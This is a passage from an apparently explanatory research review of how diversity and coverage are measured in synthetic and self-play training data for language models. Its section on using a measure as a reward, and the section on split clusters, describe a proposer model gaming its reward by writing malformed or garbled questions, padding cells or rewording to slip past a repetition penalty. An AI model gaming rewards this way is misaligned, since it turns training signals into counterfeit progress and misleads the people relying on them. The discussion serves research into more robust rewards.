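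Li and colleagues measure coverage by counting features inside a language model. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognizable themes. In their dictionary of 65,536 features, one responds to questions about whom to rob and another to questions about cheating in exams. Others respond to something trivial, such as the word "According."

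To compute their measure, *Feature Activation Coverage* (FAC), the researchers have GPT-4o mini read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task. They then run a reference collection, called the anchor set, through the model and record which relevant features become active. FAC is the share of those features that at least one example in the generated dataset also activates. If the anchor set activates 250 relevant features and the generated set activates 200 of them, FAC is 0.8.

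The features that remain inactive are a list of what to write next. For each one, Li and colleagues have a language model write several candidate examples from a description of the feature. They choose one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, show the model both as a contrast, and keep only new examples that activate the feature. A spread measure can't provide such a list because it doesn't describe what is missing.

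Grid counts and FAC only measure whether each cell or feature appears, not how often, so they would miss the imbalance in the earlier example with 100 task types. Li and colleagues tested a version of FAC that weights each feature by how often it appears. A classifier trained on examples chosen with this version did slightly worse than one trained on examples chosen with the simple version. Frequency may matter little when filling gaps with a few hundred examples, but it could matter more in a self-play loop, where common tasks can take up most of the training.

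### Which measures predict training results

A measure of variety is more useful if it predicts how well a model trained on the data will perform. Spread predicts this inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues trained text classifiers on datasets that Llama 2 wrote at low, medium and high temperature. When Llama 2 was given no examples, DCScore rose from 482 at the lowest temperature to 2,082 at the highest, but classifier accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 90.4%. When it was given examples, DCScore rose from 1,376 to 2,048 and accuracy from 70.1% to 73.4%. More spread went with higher accuracy within each group but not across the two groups, since the least varied dataset written without examples trained a far better classifier than the most varied dataset written with them.

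Wu and colleagues report a stronger relationship for their grid. They drew 36 datasets of equal size from the pool, varying coverage separately from *information depth*, an estimate of how much a model can learn from each instruction. Depth depends on how much fine-tuning reduces the model's error on the instruction and on how many skills the instruction involves. Together, coverage and depth explained more than 70% of the variation in the trained models' error on held-out instructions.

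However, the held-out instructions were a random sample of the same pool, so a dataset that covers more of the pool should do better on them. The regression doesn't show whether this holds for kinds of tasks the pool lacks. The 70% is also a joint figure, so it doesn't show how well coverage predicts performance by itself.

In a test on detecting toxic messages, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the FAC of a synthetic dataset and the performance of a classifier trained with it. The usual measures did much worse. Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 had correlations of about −0.58 and −0.33, so datasets with more varied wording tended to train worse classifiers. The evenness of word pairs had a correlation of about 0.57, while embedding measures had weak and inconsistent correlations.

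The figure of 0.95 applies only to toxicity detection. For the other tasks the correlations were:

- 0.88 for steering a model's tendency to flatter
- 0.85 for predicting which of two answers people prefer
- 0.79 for steering its expressed wish to survive
- 0.72 for following instructions

The two steering results have a very narrow basis, because Li and colleagues found only five missing features for flattery and seven for survival.

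Correlations between datasets also can't establish that coverage caused the better results, but Li and colleagues have more direct evidence. They generated examples for 30%, 60%, 90% and all of the missing toxicity features, and performance rose at each step, even when they held the number of examples at 200. A classifier's average precision was 62.6% when they targeted missing features, 50.6% when they targeted random features, and 45.6% when they targeted thinly populated clusters of the model's raw embeddings. The last comparison is between the researchers' own method and a baseline they built themselves.

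They also ran something close to a second round of self-improvement. After training a model on the first batch of synthetic examples, they found 113 features still missing and generated examples for those. The new examples activated about 64% of the features, and average precision rose from 61.1% to 64.2%. This suggests that measuring coverage can reveal useful gaps for at least one more round.

It's much less clear that FAC would work for the tasks in R-Zero and *Absolute Zero*. Training on examples chosen by FAC raised scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points across three models. On a coding benchmark, the gains were 0 to 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the features of a single layer may be too simple to represent multistep reasoning. If so, two problems that need quite different proofs could activate the same features.

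### Broader data against more data

*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared breadth and quantity more directly, for agents that use software tools. The target is a pool of 373 tools for finance, medicine, biology, academic research and general use. DIVE runs the tools first and then has a language model write a question that the recorded results can answer, so every question has at least one known way to answer it.

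In the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,000 worked examples while widening the pool from the 174 tools in the finance set to all 373. They compared this with using examples limited to web search and browsing and increasing their number from 12,000 to 48,000. They tested the models on nine outside benchmarks, and the table gives simple averages of the ten scores they report. It also includes runs in which they added examples but kept the finance tools, and runs in which they added both examples and tools.

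| Training tasks | Tools in the pool | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and browsing | 2 | 12,000 | 21.5 |
| Search and browsing | 2 | 48,000 | 22.7 |
| Finance | 174 | 12,000 | 21.9 |
| Finance | 174 | 48,000 | 27.0 |
| All domains | 373 | 12,000 | 29.9 |
| All domains | 373 | 48,000 | 31.8 |

Widening the pool at 12,000 examples raised the average by 8 points. Quadrupling the search and browsing examples raised it by about 1 point, and the average was slightly higher at 24,000 than at 48,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity is better than quantity, even with a quarter of the data.

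But the search and browsing set is an extreme case, since it never has more than two tools. The finance runs are a fairer comparison because they start from the same 12,000 examples as the widening runs. Adding 36,000 finance examples gained 5 points, while widening the pool without adding examples gained 8. Breadth still helped more, but by a much smaller margin. Its advantage also depends on the benchmark. The broad set of 12,000 examples and the narrow set of 48,000 tied at 50.1 on one search benchmark and were within a point of each other on two more. The large gaps were mostly on tasks with specialized tools, such as medical records, where the broad set scored 47.6 and the narrow set 29.7.

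The models given the larger sets may also not have trained on all of their data. All the models trained for 300 steps. If they used the main DIVE model's batch size of 64, each processed only 19,200 examples, which is fewer than half of the 48,000 available in the largest set. The experiment would then be a good test of whether a fixed amount of training should go to broader tasks, but a poor test of how much four times the data can help.

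DIVE measures *behavioral* coverage by examining what a solver does with a task instead of how the task reads. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tasks, so this isn't an experiment in self-play. Chen and colleagues had another model solve samples of 4,000 tasks and recorded which tools it used. The solver used 58% of the tools on tasks that had gone through one cycle of evidence-gathering and rewriting, and 92% on tasks that had gone through three. Every measurement requires solving the tasks, and the result depends partly on the solver's tendencies.

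### Learnable structure during self-play

*Epiplexity* estimates how much reusable structure a particular model can learn from a set of prompts, rather than how much the prompts differ. Liu and colleagues use it because a model learns little from either repetition or randomness. A thousand copies of an easy task contain little structure, and a thousand strings of random digits contain none that would help a model predict the next string.

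Formally, epiplexity is the description length of the best model that fits within a fixed budget of size and computation. The best model is the one that minimizes the sum of its own description length and the expected length of the data when the model is used to encode it. The expected length of the encoded data counts as noise for any learner with that budget.

In practice, Liu and colleagues train an observer model on the dataset, subtract its prediction error on each piece of text after training from its error when it first saw that piece, and add up the differences. If the errors on three pieces are 10, 8 and 6 bits at first and 5 bits each after training, the estimate is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 bits. They stop training at the pass through the data where the sum of this estimate and the remaining error is lowest.

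They applied this to nine rounds of *Absolute Zero*'s coding game with a 3-billion-parameter model. The solver's reward was higher in the last round than in the first for all three types of puzzle. Epiplexity jumped between a low and a high level and did not follow the reward.

| Puzzle type | Solver reward, round 1 → 9 | Proposer reward, round 1 → 9 | Epiplexity in the low rounds (thousand bits) | Epiplexity in the high rounds (thousand bits) |
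|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.30 → −0.15 | −0.78 → −0.33 | 76–77 | 459–474 |
| Abduction | 0.15 → 0.94 | −0.15 → −0.46 | 49–50 | 163–183 |
| Deduction | −0.04 → 0.32 | −0.07 → 0.04 | 45 | 146–160 |

Liu and colleagues describe rewards as rising for all three task types, but the proposer's reward for abduction fell almost throughout. This fall would be expected if the solver was mastering the proposer's abduction tasks, since *Absolute Zero* rewards the proposer less for tasks the solver usually gets right. The solver's reward on these tasks could rise because the solver was improving or because the tasks were getting easier, and the reward alone isn't enough to tell which.

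The researchers interpret the jumps in epiplexity as a sign of unstable training, but the jumps could also come from the way epiplexity is estimated. The induction values are all close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits, and it would be surprising if the puzzles' structure grew sixfold and shrank again between rounds. The stopping rule could produce this pattern if a small change in the data moved the best stopping point from an early pass to a later one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reward is a poor guide to the state of the prompt set, but it doesn't establish that epiplexity is a good one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not yet widely validated.

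Even a reliable epiplexity score wouldn't measure coverage. A large set of intricate algebra problems might give a model plenty to learn but contain no geometry. The score also depends on the model observing the data. Liu and colleagues found that the epiplexity of the same data first rose with the observing model's size and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorizing the data. Their central claim is that self-improvement lasts only if learnable information increases from round to round. They argue that this requires a proposer and verifier that keep pace with the solver, a growing budget for model size and computation, and information from outside the loop. The nine fluctuating rounds lacked these features, so they don't show that adding them would produce a steady increase.

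### The choice of representation

Each of these measures depends on a decision about which differences count. Chen and colleagues compared 48,000 DIVE examples with 48,000 search and browsing examples in several ways, none of which gives the true difference in diversity. The DIVE set covered 186 times as many tools and had 20 times as many distinct sequences of tool calls, but only about twice as many distinct graphs of how the calls depended on one another.

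The choice of threshold can also determine whether a generation method appears to cover most of the target or less than half of it. For the toxicity data that Li and colleagues generated, FAC was 82% when any activation of a feature counted, 46% with a threshold of 1, and 41% with a threshold of 2.

Diversity metrics may also count repetition that people ignore. When Zhu and colleagues asked three people to compare the diversity of generated texts, they tended to ignore identical openings and judge the text that followed. The identical openings still lowered DCScore. Self-written prompts often share a template, so a varied prompt set could look repetitive for a similar reason. Removing the template before measuring would help, though someone has to decide which text belongs to it.

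Measuring coverage against a reference set makes the target explicit but limits it to what the set contains. If the anchor set for FAC included no questions about probability, a proposer that never wrote one would not score lower for it. Prompts can therefore cover 100% of a reference set without covering the whole task space.

### Using a measure as a reward

These weaknesses matter more when the measure is part of the proposer's reward, because training then favors whatever raises the score. A proposer could raise an embedding distance by attaching unrelated stories to the same equation. It could raise a count of occupied cells by placing one odd question in each cell and writing algebra the rest of the time. It could also raise a Vendi score by writing many malformed questions, since broken text is often unlike everything else.

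Requiring quality in a diversity formula helps only if the formula applies the requirement consistently. Shypula and colleagues use two formulas for diversity among valid programs. One is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the total number of programs. The other is the share of pairs that differ, and for code, a pair counts as different if one program works and the other doesn't. Twenty copies of a single working program score 0 on the pairwise formula. Replacing ten of the copies with broken programs raises the score to 0.53, because 100 of the 190 pairs now combine a working program with a broken one. The counting formula gives 0.05 in both cases. The inconsistency may do little harm in evaluation, which is all the formulas were used for, but training a proposer on the pairwise formula would reward it for breaking half its output.

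A partial safeguard is to reward one coverage measure and monitor another that is not rewarded. This works only if the two measures miss different things. A Vendi score and an average distance computed from the same embeddings would both miss any difference that the embeddings don't capture, but a record of which tools or methods the solver used might show it.

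## What happens to the questions during self-play training

Three research groups have examined the questions that R-Zero and its close variants produce, and each found repetition that R-Zero's penalty for shared wording misses.

### How rewards concentrate the questions

Sampling alone doesn't change a proposer's probabilities, so a common kind of question stays equally common from round to round. Reward training makes the kinds that earn higher rewards more common, and these changes compound.

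Suppose one template makes up 10% of a proposer's questions at the start, and each training step multiplies its odds against all other questions by 1.2. R-Zero gives the proposer five steps per round. The template's share would be 22% after one round, 41% after two, 63% after three and 91% after five. The factor of 1.2 is invented, and a real one would vary from step to step, but any lasting advantage would also increase the template's share.

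Even a small advantage is enough, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. If three questions in a group of four earn 0.50 and the fourth earns 0.51, the fourth is reinforced as strongly as if it had earned 1 and the others 0. The advantage only has to be reliable. A template that earns 0.6 every time will beat a broader kind of question that earns 1 on two attempts in five and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.4.

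*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such templates are easy to find in language. In a game like Go, creating a hard position generally means finding one that is strategically demanding. No comparable rules ensure that a written question is hard, so a proposer can earn its reward with any template that splits the solver's answers.

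Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found some evidence in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* that training the proposer makes its output less varied. They ran *Absolute Zero* with coding models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy fell during self-play, but with the smaller model it stayed higher when they stopped training the proposer.

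But one model plays both roles in *Absolute Zero*, so dropping the proposer's updates also reduces the total amount of training, and Chae and colleagues attribute the difference to that reduction. A model can also become more certain of its next word without writing fewer kinds of task. In another run, they replaced the proposer's reward with R-Zero's difficulty reward, which peaks at an even split, and the change barely affected entropy. The fall in entropy therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact shape of the reward.

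### Questions that return in later rounds

The solver's progress can counteract this concentration, because the proposer gets less reward for a template once the solver masters it and may move to another kind of question.

However, the solver trains on a new set in each round, so it may become less consistent on kinds of question it no longer practices. The old template would then earn a high reward again. The repetition penalty doesn't prevent this because it applies only within a batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues call this pattern mode cycling.

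Li and colleagues give the example of a question that came up in several rounds. It asks for the number of ways to arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS so that no two vowels are adjacent. One version begins "Find the number of ways" and another "How many ways can you." They present these as rewordings that BLEU misses, but the two versions share a run of 14 words. Their BLEU score is about 0.69 by the standard formula, ignoring punctuation, and R-Zero groups questions that score above 0.5. The penalty would have caught this pair if both versions had appeared in the same batch, so the example actually illustrates the lack of any comparison between rounds.

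Another pair of questions from Li and colleagues illustrates the wording problem better. One asks how many ways there are to paint 10 houses in a row with three colors. In the other, a mayor assigns one of ten colors to each of 20 numbered houses. In both questions, neighboring houses must have different colors. The two texts share only a few short phrases, but Li and colleagues treat them as the same counting problem.

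To measure repetition beneath the wording, they had a coding model turn each question into a short Python function that solves it. The variables have generic names, and the numbers in the question become inputs. The embedding of this function then represents the question. They computed two measures from these embeddings:

- Repetition within a round is the average similarity between pairs of questions from that round.
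- Repetition across rounds is the average of two similarities, one between a new question and its closest match among the stored earlier questions, and one between the new question and all of them.

Li and colleagues used the Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In R-Zero, the repetition penalty fell from round to round while both of these measures rose.

In another check, GPT-4o compared new questions with their three closest predecessors. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. The levels themselves are a poor measure of how many questions were really copies, because GPT-4o's instructions were to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique, even if one was geometry and the other algebra, and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt.

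The rise is more informative, but part of it could come from the growth of the store of earlier questions. The share can still fall as the store grows, as it did from 59% to 53% in Li and colleagues' proposed loop, which penalizes similarity to the store.

Repetition within a round is the better evidence of narrowing because it doesn't depend on the store, but it is affected by how problems are translated into code. Many competition problems require finding the smallest positive integer with some property, and a coding model might turn all of them into a loop that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on. If such problems became more common, measured repetition would rise even if the properties involved quite different mathematics.

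### How split clusters weaken the penalty

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted types of question directly in *Questioning the Questions*. They ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and randomly sampled 200 questions from the filtered set in round five. Chengsong Huang is also the first author of R-Zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol then sorted the questions into types. Two questions belonged to the same type if they had the same distinctive mathematical setup and asked for the same kind of result. A shared topic or general technique wasn't enough, so this definition of repetition is narrower than the one GPT-4o used for *R-Diverse*.

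The three largest types made up 119 of the 200 questions in the sample (59.5%). In a comparison across rounds, the share of the five largest types rose from 17.0% in round one to 69.0% in round five. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't told which round or method a question came from, and the researchers averaged the results over three random orderings of each sample.

When Li and colleagues applied R-Zero's word-overlap clustering to the round-five questions, the largest question type split into 22 clusters. This affects the penalty on each question, which is the size of its cluster divided by the batch size. Suppose the type has 60 questions in a batch of 200, and the solver's answers to each question split evenly, so each question's reward is 1 before the penalty.

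| How the clustering divides the 60 questions | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 60 | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| One cluster of 39 and 21 single questions | 0.129 | 0.87 |
| 22 clusters of nearly equal size | 0.014 | 0.99 |

A question whose type appears only once in the batch has a penalty of 0.005. If the common type forms one cluster, the rare question earns about 0.3 more than each common one. If the common type splits into 22 nearly equal clusters, the rare question earns less than 0.01 more. Moving one of the solver's ten answers into or out of the majority changes the reward by 0.2, so a difference of less than 0.01 decides which of two questions earns more only when the solver's answers are split as evenly for one as for the other.

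The uneven split also rewards rewording. A question in the cluster of 39 has a penalty of 0.195, while a single question has a penalty of 0.005, even though both are the same type. Training therefore favors unusual wordings of the common type, and as these spread, the average penalty falls. This could produce the pattern in *R-Diverse*, where repetition rose while the penalty fell.

Even so, the penalty helps. When Huang and colleagues removed it from R-Zero, the solver's average score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 28.7 in general reasoning. The penalty may be preventing the crudest copying, which a measure of shared wording detects well.

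The 69% also can't be attributed entirely to the proposer, because the sample came from questions that had already passed the difficulty window. If a type made up 10% of what the proposer wrote but passed the window six times as often as other questions, it would make up 40% of the training set. The solver changes every round, so the types that pass most often can change too. Whether the concentration comes from the proposer or the filter makes no difference to the solver's training, which uses only the filtered questions. Sorting a sample of unfiltered questions from each round in the same way would help show how much comes from the proposer's probabilities and how much from the filter.

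### An early shift toward easy questions

Dineen and colleagues ran five rounds of a slightly modified R-Zero, also with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, and repeated each run three times. Most of the change in the questions came between rounds 1 and 2, and the Vendi score, epiplexity and the proposer's entropy had settled by round 2. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat throughout, so anyone monitoring only those two would have missed the change.

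Another sign of the change was a rise in what Dineen and colleagues call "mean difficulty," from 0.50 to 0.86 with the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the larger one. They compare these values with 0.7, the upper limit of the difficulty window, which applies to the share of the solver's answers that agree. Higher values therefore mean *easier* questions, despite the measure's name.

Other results fit this reading. In the final round, only 11.8% of the smaller proposer's questions and 6.4% of the larger one's fell within the window. One of the larger proposer's questions from that round, written in response to a prompt for a competition problem, is about Sarah, who wants to bake 60 cookies and has five trays that hold 12 each. The question is how many batches she needs if each batch uses all five trays, and the answer is one.

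This shift is puzzling because a question outside the window receives no reward. The solver may have improved faster than the proposer could adapt, since it trained for up to 20 steps in each round and the proposer for up to six. The low pass rate could also explain why the questions then changed so little. GRPO compares four questions at a time and gets no signal about difficulty when all four receive zero reward. If each question has a 6.4% chance of landing in the window, all four will miss it in about 77% of groups.

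It's less certain that the questions became less varied. Of the measures that settled early, only the Vendi score directly measures variety among the questions. Easy questions can still cover many topics, and a proposer can choose its words confidently on every one of those topics.

Dineen and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score for all questions up to a given round. With the larger model, it was 40.0 for round one and 42.2 for all five rounds together. With the smaller model, it rose from 44.6 to 52.1. The last four rounds added the equivalent of about two completely different questions with the larger model and about eight with the smaller one. This is good evidence that the proposer found little that was new after the first round. These scores can't be used to tell whether later rounds were narrower than the first, because the first round's questions stay in the pool.

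If narrowing sets in by round two, it doesn't immediately stop the solver from improving. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model's score didn't fall until round four, when it dropped from 49.1 to 46.5. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. Narrowing may contribute to these later declines, but so may other factors. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) attributes the stability of self-play mainly to which tasks a loop admits to training, and *Questioning the Questions* finds that invalid questions contribute more to late declines than repeated ones do.

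### Evidence that training can add variety

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a topic such as three-digit arithmetic and trained it as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote one problem at a time and was updated every five steps.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues had the model write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training, in 400 batches of 16, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. The problems it wrote during training were more varied, and the solver learned more from them. The researchers suggest that a model may struggle to follow an instruction to be diverse or difficult, and that a reward based on the solver's performance gives it a more concrete target.

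The sample problems become more elaborate during training. The first is 563 + 247 − 189. By step 10 the model writes 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, and by step 20 it writes a problem with parentheses and a cube.

The evidence for greater variety is thin, however. It comes from a plot made with principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces many features to the few directions along which the data vary most. The researchers report no diversity score with it, and they made this comparison only for arithmetic, where questions can vary mostly in their numbers, operations and expression length.

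The plot also combines problems from many stages of training. If the proposer wrote only short sums at first and only long expressions later, the combined set would look well spread even though each stage was narrow. The finding that problems written during training are more varied than a set written in advance therefore doesn't rule out that they became less varied from round to round.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the proposer, because the two sets differ in their instructions, in how many problems the model wrote per request, and in whether the proposer was training. A better control is a proposer that writes problems during training but is never updated. Chen and colleagues tested one but report only the solver's performance.

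| Proposer | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated every five steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |
| Never updated | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Model before self-play | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |

On multiplication, the test for the arithmetic task, the untrained proposer produced nearly all of the gain. The 1.4-point difference between it and the trained proposer is smaller than the variation between its three runs. Whatever made the problems written during training more useful apparently didn't require much training of the proposer. Updating the proposer helped more with linear equations and programming, but the researchers didn't compare variety on those tasks.

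Their reward may also cause less narrowing than R-Zero's. The proposer receives 1 when some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise. Every kind of problem that produces this partial agreement can receive the full reward, so GRPO is less likely to favor one kind over another. R-Zero's reward is highest for an even split, which gives an advantage to whichever template comes closest to it. Nobody has compared the two rewards on the variety of the questions they produce.

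### Differences between the training runs

Findings differ on whether questions get harder or easier. Chae and colleagues tested two models on 800 deduction puzzles from different stages of *Absolute Zero* training and found that the later ones were harder. *Absolute Zero* gives the highest reward for puzzles that the solver rarely gets right, which should make the puzzles harder over time.

The contrast with R-Zero is harder to explain. In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues show R-Zero's questions growing more complex. An early one asks for the smallest number whose square has twice as many divisors as the number itself. By round five, the proposer makes up a property called "super-divisible" and combines it with another condition. These are selected examples, but they look nothing like the cookie question, even though both studies used Qwen3 base models of the same sizes.

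Differences in training may be responsible. Dineen and colleagues trained the solver to match the answer the proposer had written, whereas R-Zero uses the majority vote. Their proposer also trained with a batch size of 16, compared with 128 in *R-Diverse*. The three diagnoses therefore come from different training loops. This makes their agreement on hidden repetition more convincing, but a figure from one, such as the 69% share of the five largest types, may not apply to the others.

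All three diagnoses come from small Qwen3 base models writing mathematics problems for a reward based on self-consistency. They also come from papers that propose a remedy for the problem they diagnose. However, *R-Diverse* and *Questioning the Questions* found the same direction of change using different judges and definitions of repetition.

Researchers have measured other kinds of task much less. The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists the collapse of task diversity as an open problem where answers can't be checked. It describes proposers as favoring familiar, cleanly structured tasks over subtle metaphors and rare logical paradoxes. Sorting a few hundred tasks without checkable answers from each round by type, as Li and colleagues did for mathematics, would test that description directly.

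## Rewarding questions for being new

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares each question only with others in the same batch, and only by wording. One possible remedy is to store earlier questions and reward the proposer more for writing questions unlike them. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve solutions by copying the best candidates with random changes, worked on this idea long before language models wrote their own training prompts.

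### Novelty search

An evolutionary algorithm normally scores candidates by an objective, such as how close a robot gets to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such a score can lead a search into a dead end, because the steps toward a solution may at first score worse. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for instance, a person has to push their fingers together before pulling them out.

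Their alternative is *novelty search*, which scores a candidate by how far its behavior is from behaviors the search has already found:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) ÷ *k*

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances to the *k* most similar behaviors. These neighbors come from the current population and from an *archive*, a lasting store of candidates that were unusually novel when they first appeared. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce. The objective does not affect the score and only determines when the program stops.

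Suppose a single number describes each behavior, the search has already found 1, 2, 3 and 10, and *k* is 2. A candidate at 2.5 is 0.5 away from both of its nearest neighbors, 2 and 3, so it scores 0.5. A candidate at 6 is 3 away from 3 and 4 away from 10, so it scores the average, 3.5. If the search then finds more candidates near 6, scores there fall and the search shifts to other areas.

The distance is between behaviors because very different genomes can produce the same behavior. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, a genome described a neural network that controlled a simulated robot. Thousands of different networks might all drive the robot into the same corner, and a search for new genomes could keep collecting them. The robot can end up in far fewer places than there are networks, so a search for new end points soon has to find a way out of the corner.

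When a model writes its own training prompts, a question's wording is like a genome, and what the solver has to do to answer it is like the behavior. Penalizing shared wording therefore has the same weakness as searching for new genomes, because differently worded questions can require the solver to do the same thing.

Lehman and Stanley tested their method on two mazes with dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal but leave a wall in between. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, another rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, and a third assigned scores at random. All three used the same settings and could evaluate up to 250,000 robots per run.

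| What the score rewarded | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| A new finishing position | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

On the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning random scores. On the easier maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as rewarding closeness to the goal.

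Novelty search didn't need a precise description of behavior. When Lehman and Stanley divided the harder maze into a 4 × 4 grid and treated all finishing positions in a square as the same, it still solved the maze, though it took about three times as long. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That description treats robots in opposite parts of the maze as identical if they are equally far from the goal. Describing questions only by the solver's self-consistency would have the same defect, since the solver can be equally self-consistent on an algebra question and a geometry question.

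*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* relates the effect of a new description of behavior partly to how likely a candidate's descendants are to reach a given level of fitness. On this account, a description is useful if it helps the search keep candidates whose descendants are likely to reach that level.

### Novelty that teaches nothing

The main objection to novelty search is that there can be endless new behaviors that aren't worth finding. Lehman and Stanley saw this problem when they removed two of the harder maze's outer walls, which let a robot finish somewhere new by wandering farther outside. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, though rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100.

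Language is more like the open maze than the closed one, because a proposer can always add another character, unit or condition to a question. Most of these additions won't teach the solver anything.

Noise is an even easier source of novelty. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) describes this as the "noisy TV" problem. If an agent is rewarded for seeing unfamiliar images, it can collect that reward forever by watching a screen full of static. A proposer could do the same by writing garbled questions that resemble nothing in the archive.

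Lehman and Stanley suggested requiring candidates to meet some minimal standard before their novelty counts, much as organisms in nature can live in very different ways but all have to reproduce. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a related requirement part of their definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended if its output remains both novel and learnable to an observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) restates the two conditions in terms of how well the observer can predict the output:

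- The output is *novel* if an observer who stops learning at any point will find that some later output is harder to predict.
- The output is *learnable* if seeing more of the past output makes the observer better at predicting what follows.

Static isn't learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame. It isn't novel under this definition either, because it is no harder to predict in the second hour than in the first. Sums with freshly drawn numbers fail the novelty condition for the same reason, though a simple distance score might count each one as new.

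Both conditions depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an average Go player watching AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. As AlphaZero improves, its play eventually becomes too unusual for that player to learn from, while an expert could keep learning for longer. They also see no reason in principle why a system couldn't be its own observer.

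In a loop that trains on its own questions, the solver is the natural choice of observer. R-Zero's difficulty reward is already a rough test of learnability, though nonsense questions can also pass it. The methods below add different rewards for novelty to this test.

### An archive of past questions

*R-Diverse*, by Li and colleagues, is the closest of these methods to novelty search. After each round, it archives every question that passed the difficulty window, and the proposer then loses reward for writing questions similar to the archived ones. The method compares questions by what they require, using the same code embeddings that Li and colleagues used to measure repetition in R-Zero.

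The archive penalty has two parts:

penalty = ½ · (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · (average similarity − 0.25)

Either part counts as zero if it would be negative. The part based on the highest similarity compares a question with the closest one in the archive, so it discourages copying. The part based on the average similarity uses the whole archive, so it also discourages questions that copy no earlier question but are of a kind the archive already has many of.

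If *s* is the solver's self-consistency, the proposer's reward is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, minus the archive penalty and a penalty for repetition within the batch. The table compares two invented questions and leaves out the batch penalty.

| | Familiar question | Newer question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers out of 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Difficulty reward | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Highest similarity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
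| Average similarity | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Archive penalty | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Reward | 0.20 | 0.325 |

The newer question gets a higher reward even though it splits the solver's answers less evenly. But the penalty doesn't rule out copying. An exact copy has a highest similarity of 1, which lowers its reward by 0.25. It can still get half of the maximum reward if it splits the solver's answers evenly and is unlike most of the archive.

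Novelty search averages over a few neighbors, while R-Diverse uses both the single nearest question and an average over the entire archive. That archive-wide average could penalize a rare kind of question just because it lies between several common kinds. Novelty search stores only novel candidates. R-Diverse also stores repeated questions, so its penalty on a common kind grows as more questions of that kind enter the archive.

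R-Diverse also trains the solver on old questions from the archive, so that it doesn't forget how to answer them while the proposer generates different ones. From the second round on, old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set.

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 base model for five rounds. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
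|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

By round five, R-Zero had lost nearly all its gains with the smaller model, while R-Diverse was still improving. R-Diverse's later improvement was limited to mathematics. Between rounds three and five, its average on three general reasoning benchmarks went from 31.5 to 31.4 with the smaller model and from 35.3 to 35.5 with the larger one. The proposer writes only mathematics questions, so new ones may add little outside mathematics.

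The researchers also removed parts of the method from the smaller model's training. Its score fell from 52.6 to 49.9 without the archive penalty, to 50.8 without the translation into code, and to 51.2 when the solver no longer trained on stored questions. Each part appears to help, including the reuse of old questions, so the full gain can't be attributed to novelty alone.

Li and colleagues ran another test that comes close to checking novelty and learnability separately. They sampled 200 of the smaller proposer's questions from each round, used GPT-4o's answers as the answer key, and tested the solver from every stage of training on every set.

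| Questions from | Solver before training | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 3 | Solver after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
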